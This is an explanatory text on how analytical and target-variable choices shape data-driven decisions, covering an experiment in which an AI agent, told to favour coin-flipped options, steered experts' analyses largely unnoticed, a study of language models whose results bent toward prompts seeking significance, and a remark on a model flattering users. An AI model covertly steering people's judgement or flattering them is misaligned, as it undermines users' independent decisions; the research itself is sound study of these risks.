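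The analysts had four decisions to make along the way, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level, or by *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed over time.
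- They could assess all the cooperative's farms or only the enrolled ones.
- They could give every farm the same weight, or weight farms by how much they produce.

Choices like these can decide the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advice raises a farm's yield from 5,000 to 5,500 kilograms per hectare and its costs from $1,000 to $1,150. Yield per hectare rises by 10%, but yield per dollar falls by roughly 4%, from 5 kilograms to about 4.8. Weighting can also change the result. If nine small farms gain 1% each and one large farm with half the total production gains 10%, the average gain is 1.9% per farm but 5.5% by production.

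For each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 92% of the time when choosing an outcome measure. The agent's preference for an option raised the probability that participants chose it by 72 percentage points, which equals 86% − 14% if they followed the agent equally often in both directions. When participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

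The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By then, though, the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

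When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The researchers had picked decisions on which either option was defensible, so none of these people made a mistake. For 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view yet. Accepting a sound argument is reasonable in that situation. But a board that hires an expert expects the expert's judgement about what to measure, and here it mostly got the result of a coin flip. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors would not find this.

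The setting probably made participants more willing to follow the AI. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of analysis experience. However, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. The researchers registered their study plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

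An ordinary agent has no secret instruction to take sides, but it still favors some options. When the researchers ran the agent without such an instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The study can't show how strongly people follow an agent that mentions its default in passing without arguing for it.

IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. AI also cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. On those figures, a manager who banned the agent to protect analysts' independence would get slower and much less reliable work.

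### What happens when models do the whole analysis

Results can still vary a great deal when no human analyst is involved. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) builds on earlier projects that gave many teams of researchers the same data. In the best known of these, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and the other nine did not.

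Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with four language models and ran 4,946 analyses. They used the referee data, data from an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, and American election surveys. Every run on a dataset had the same hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but the model chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical method to use. Another language model then audited each run and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods, which left 3,303.

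The surviving runs still produced different results. The survey question was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The models had pooled different survey years and adjusted for different variables, among other differences.

The wording of the prompt also affected the conclusions. The researchers wrote five prompts, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged the model to search for a significant result. The share of audited runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two prompts by 34 percentage points for the surveys and 66 for the programming experiment. Most of this difference came from telling the model to look for support, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

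The audit caught some of this, rejecting 57% of runs with the most biased prompt and 23% with the neutral one. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did. All four models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may refuse such prompts more often or vary less.

Selective reporting takes very little effort under these conditions. Suppose 30% of sound analyses would support a company's claim. If the company runs five independent analyses and publishes the most favourable, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one that supports the claim (1 − 0.7⁵). Every step in the published analysis could withstand scrutiny. Bertran and colleagues add that the same ease lets an honest researcher run hundreds of analyses and report the whole spread of results, which was impractical for almost everyone when each analysis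 needed a human team.

These results can be reconciled with those for the agent that picked the same options in 91% of its runs. That figure covers a few large decisions by one model with one prompt, while Bertran and colleagues varied the models and prompts and also counted many small decisions. A single model could consistently measure the same thing and still get different estimates because it cleans the data differently each time. Bertran and colleagues also fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so their results don't capture disagreement about what to measure.

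Another danger of shared habits is that agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. If two analysts make the cooperative's four decisions at random, all four choices match about 6% of the time. If both follow the same agent's preferences 86% of the time, they match on any one decision with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, and on all four about 33% of the time. A reader who sees two experts reach the same answer by the same route would naturally feel more confident, even though the second analysis adds little independent judgement. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of a "false consensus" of this kind, including in AI safety reviews.

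As models do more of this work, whoever writes the prompt or trains the model will decide more of the formulation, often without knowing there was a choice. Better models will help with the parts they can work out from general knowledge. Opus 5.5 usually inferred from a list of columns that a child-welfare investigation might change what happens to a child, but it couldn't have worked out how the screeners at a particular hotline choose families, so someone still has to provide that information.

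## Checking a formulation

A team can write down most of what matters about a formulation before training starts, including local facts that no model could infer. A reviewer can then check the formulation in seven steps:

1. Write down the construct, the target variable, the task type, the output space and the training signal.
2. List at least one rejected alternative for each, with the reason.
3. State what the system cannot say.
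4. Test whether the target is a valid measure of the construct.
5. Compare the leading alternatives on the same data.
6. Consult the people affected while the formulation can still change.
7. Decide in advance what would lead to a revision.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with long-term illnesses and a care programme with 100 places. In this invented case, the record for the first two steps might look like this:

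| Element | Choice | Rejected alternative | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Need for extra care over the next year | Benefit from the programme | Nobody has run a trial of the programme |
| Target variable | Unplanned days in hospital | Number of active chronic conditions | Some clinics record conditions more carefully than others |
| Task type | Regression, with places going to the highest predictions | Classification into high and low need | It would treat 10 days in hospital like 60 |
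| Output space | One number of days per patient | A range of likely values | Staff found ranges hard to use |
| Training signal | Recorded days, with squared error | Recorded days, with absolute error | It would largely ignore a few very long stays |

The reasons for rejecting alternatives deserve the closest reading because some may stop applying. For example, the hospital could run a trial or improve its clinics' records, which may make two of the rejected alternatives available later. If nobody on the team can name an alternative, they probably used a default formulation.

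For the third step, the hospital might write that the system can't show whether the programme would keep a patient out of hospital, how much pain a patient is in at home, or how ill people who avoid hospitals are. Nurses who use the ranking should see this statement too, because they may know some of these things.

### Testing the target

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt tests that social scientists use for constructs such as intelligence. One is for reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. The other seven are for *construct validity*, the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. The hospital could apply them like this:

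| Property | Question | A test for "unplanned days in hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measure stay the same when the construct hasn't changed? | Start the year in January, then in February, and compare the results for patients whose health was stable |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Have a nurse read the files of the ten highest and ten lowest patients |
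| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | List what "need" includes and mark what hospital days leave out |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Compare it with nurses' full assessments of a sample of patients |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Check whether equally ill patients have fewer days if they live further away |
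| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that played no part in building it? | See whether patients with more days are likelier to move into a nursing home later |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Check whether measured need rises with poverty |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Track who gets places, and whether doctors start admitting patients to qualify them |

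Some failures are easy to spot once somebody looks. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over one month, starting from the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Moving the start date and recalculating would have exposed the problem. The discriminant test would have exposed the flaw in the health-cost algorithm.

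High accuracy on test data does not establish predictive validity, because a model can accurately predict a poor proxy. Convergent validity can also give false reassurance when the tools being compared share a flaw. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools because they all use arrests as a proxy for crime.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a reviewer can't add up the results and declare a pass. Content validity is especially hard to establish when people disagree about what the construct means, and the team then at least has to say which meaning it chose. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same tests to language models that grade other models' answers.

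*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) turns similar ideas into questions for anyone building or buying a predictive system. The most useful question is what the team would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. A team working on a child-welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

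The team then compares the oracle's answer with the outcomes in its records. It has to say when the agency observes each outcome and for which people that outcome is likely to differ from the oracle's answer. The agency can observe another referral for every family, but Coston and colleagues note that poorer families and families of colour are more likely to be referred again whatever the true risk. The agency observes removal from home only after an investigation. Neither outcome is clearly better, but knowing how each fails helps a reviewer decide what else to check.

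The questions also cover inputs and populations. The team should have evidence that each input is a plausible risk or protective factor for the oracle outcome, and describe how future cases will differ from past ones. In a hypothetical example, the training data run from 2015 to 2020, but in mid-2019 the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. Most of the data therefore predate the change, which brought in new kinds of calls.

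Coston and colleagues want the team to ask whether a model is appropriate at all. They criticise checklists used to confirm that a team has done everything necessary before release, because these lists are written on the assumption that the model will be released. Their last set of questions is about what the algorithm would add, such as a summary of records that hotline staff have no time to read.

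### Comparing two targets on the same patients

Validity tests may leave more than one reasonable target. Suppose the invented hospital trains one model to predict unplanned days in hospital and another to predict active chronic conditions, using the same patients and inputs. The top 100 patients on each list include 55 of the same people. Unrelated lists would share only about 10 (100 × 100 / 1,000), so the targets have a lot in common. Still, switching from days to conditions would give 45 of the 100 places to different people, changing the result for 90 of the 1,000 patients (9%).

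The team tests both models on a year before the programme began, so the programme can't have affected the outcomes:

| | On both lists (55 people) | Only on the days list (45 leave) | Only on the conditions list (45 enter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unplanned days in hospital | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Average active chronic conditions | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| People who live over an hour from the hospital | 11 | 5 | 20 |

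The people on the days list had 1,220 days in hospital between them (55 × 14 + 45 × 10), compared with 950 for the conditions list. The people on the conditions list had 655 active conditions, compared with 520 for the days list. The choice is therefore between 270 extra days and 135 extra conditions. If these totals were all that mattered, the days list would be better only if one active condition mattered less than two days in hospital, and the records can't show whether it does.

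Accuracy can't show which target the hospital should choose either. If the conditions model predicted its target much better than the days model predicted days, the hospital would learn only that conditions are easier to predict. Even when everyone agrees on the outcome to predict, accuracy can mislead. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that choosing a model only by standard accuracy measures is suboptimal when a provider can help a limited number of people. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a target can also look more predictable than it is when the records contain outcomes for only some patients.

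It is better to examine the 90 people whose places depend on the choice. Some swaps may be due to chance, which the team can check by retraining the days model several times on random samples of the same records. If the resulting lists typically share only 85 people, roughly 15 places would go to different people even if the target stayed the same.

Distance needs investigating too, because 20 of the 45 people who would enter live over an hour away, compared with 5 of those who would leave. The distant patients may have spent fewer days in hospital because they were less ill or because they couldn't get there. Ambulance records and phone calls to the clinic might help distinguish between these explanations. Finally, two nurses could read all 90 files without knowing which list each person was on, and judge who needed the most help. Their judgement would be useful but limited, since they would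 have the same incomplete records.

The strongest evidence would come from a randomised trial. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five such trials to compare ways of choosing whom to help, but they note that policymakers rarely have such data. The hospital could collect some by giving places to the 55 people on both lists and drawing lots among the other 90 for the remaining 45. Each of the 90 would have an even chance, and the results would show which group gained more from the programme. But with about 22 people from each group getting a place, one year of results would reveal only very large differences.

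### Research on multiple targets

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, offer a general way to measure how much the choice of target matters. They consider every weighted average of the predictions for the candidate targets, after putting them on a common scale:

score = α₁ × prediction for target 1 + … + α_K × prediction for target K

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. *Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a place under some weights but not others. People who would get a place under all weights, or under none, are *stable*.

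Comparing only the two original lists isn't enough to find the stable people. Suppose there are two places and three patients. Xavier scores 10 for days and 5 for conditions, Yasmin scores 5 and 10, and Pat scores 6 and 6. Pat is in the top two for either target alone. But if the two targets are weighted equally, Xavier and Yasmin each score 7.5 and Pat misses out with 6. So the invented hospital can't assume that the 55 people on both lists would keep their places under a mixture of the targets, and a mixture might also admit someone who was on neither list.

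Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested the method on a partly synthetic public version of the data behind the health-cost study, with three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses. Ambiguity was nearly 5% across targets. When they kept one target and varied the model among those that performed almost equally well, it was slightly above 2% for total costs and just above 1% for chronic illnesses. (Their formula for one target counts only people whom the original model selected, while the formula for several counts everyone, so the ratio between these figures shouldn't be taken literally.)

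More than half of the top 10% of patients stayed in that group however the targets were weighted. Watson-Daniels and colleagues see such agreement as a strong justification for a decision. It is reassuring, but all the targets may overlook the same patients. A patient who can't get to a doctor may have low costs and few recorded illnesses, and so be left out under any weighting.

They also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The best weights were 95% on chronic illnesses, 5% on total costs and zero on avoidable costs. This is close to predicting illness alone, so in this dataset most of the benefit probably came from having a better target rather than from mixing targets.

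Later work shows that comparing models can miss many possible selections. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that 10 places can be filled from 25 qualified applicants in over 3.2 million ways. In a healthcare case study, they found that sampling many equally good models missed many of the less discriminatory selections. One reason is that the models can all learn from the same skewed data to treat certain qualified people as risky. A hospital that has tried fifty models for one target therefore still has reason to try another target or a lottery.

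Sometimes the data lack the outcomes needed to decide between alternative formulations. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines data on 2,676 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 of them, so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered had it continued. The researchers tried ten ways of handling the unknown outcomes, some based on past decisions and others on the opinions of 38 experts.

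The resulting models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. A family deciding whether to continue treatment could easily act differently on those two numbers. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend predicting something else that is useful to doctors and has a knowable true value. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) explains that court cases pose a similar problem, because cases that settle never get a verdict for a model to learn from.

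### Consulting people and planning revisions

The hospital can't learn from its records how many days in hospital one chronic condition is worth, so it should ask people with a stake in the answer. It could describe two unnamed patients from the swapped groups and ask patients, carers and nurses who should get the place and why. Most people can answer that more easily than a question about target variables. In 2020, Donald Martin and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, in which community members help draw diagrams of cause and effect before anyone defines the prediction task.

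Consultation can be a token gesture, though. Newman-Griffis and colleagues cite research by Sloane and others finding that developers often ask marginalised communities for outside feedback instead of working with them from the start. In disability projects, designers may treat disabled people as testers of other people's ideas, or invite any disabled person to represent all disabled people. But a deaf applicant for benefits may know little about the problems of an applicant with chronic pain.

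A reviewer can check for this by asking when the consultation took place, who paid for participants' time, and what the consultation changed. If patients first saw the hospital's system after the team had chosen the target, they could comment on the interface but had no say in who would get help. Even a good consultation may end in disagreement, so the team should say beforehand who will make the final decision.

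Coston and colleagues suggest publishing the answers to their questions, so that communities can judge a system on more than whether it looks plausible. They also suggest review by an independent board, like those that protect research participants, though they concede that reviewers have their own biases. They had not yet asked practitioners or affected people about the questions, and left that for future work.

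The final step is to set conditions for revision before anyone has a finished system to defend. The hospital might agree to reconsider its target if nurses override more than a fifth of the recommendations, if a new clinic changes who can reach a doctor, or if the programme grows to 200 places. It should also repeat the comparison on a fixed date each year, because teams could otherwise keep postponing it.

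### Documents that record the choices

Several standard documents could hold this information, including the *ethics sheet*, which Saif Mohammad proposed in 2021. An ethics sheet covers a whole task instead of a single dataset or model. Mohammad's sheet for emotion recognition lists 50 considerations, including what a system can detect about how someone feels. A sheet like this suits standard formulations because many teams can use it before they build anything. But it can't include local facts, such as which clinics keep poor records, and a busy team may not get through 50 points.

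*Reward Reports*, which Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, are better suited to the last step. They record what designers want a system to optimise and how that changes after release. A report on GPT-4o could have recorded when OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the reward and what side effects its staff expected. The report would have helped only if someone had anticipated that the model might flatter users, or had noticed the flattery and updated the report.

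The US standards agency NIST's Special Publication 1270 (2022) divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds. This is useful for teams that look for bias only in their data. However, the guidance is voluntary and very broad, and a reviewer checking whether hospital days are a good measure of need will get more help from the validity tests.

There seems to be no controlled study showing that teams who fill in any of these documents choose better targets or treat people better. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which people who saw relevance scores chose more suitable targets, but those scores were part of the software they were using. Black and colleagues' classroom exercise gives a reason to doubt that such documents help. One group of students blamed a child-welfare tool's unfairness to Black families on its having only three racial categories, although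 this could not plausibly have caused the harm. People who make that kind of mistake could complete a form and still miss the problem.

A review can also come too late. In 2020 the lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate whether Upstart's lending model discriminated by race. The investigators tested many combinations of inputs and found a model that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate. By the time they finished, Upstart had updated its own model. Black and colleagues think it might have been quicker to look for causes of discrimination at every stage of development, including the choice of target.

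### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this record compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers' data practices to cover "the relevant design choices" and the assumptions they make about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". An employer's hiring tool would normally count as high-risk, so a company that trained one on sales figures would have to address the assumption that sales measure good work.

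As adopted in 2024, *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, the expected output, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Developers must also explain why their performance measures are appropriate. These requirements cover most of the first step of the procedure and parts of the second and fourth.

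These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them and simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into regulated products, it is August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

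It is therefore too early to know whether the rules will change anyone's formulation. Annex IV requires developers to give the rationale for their design choices, but it doesn't explicitly require them to list the targets they rejected. A reviewer could read a full description of the chosen target without learning that another defensible target would have given 45 of the 100 places to different people.
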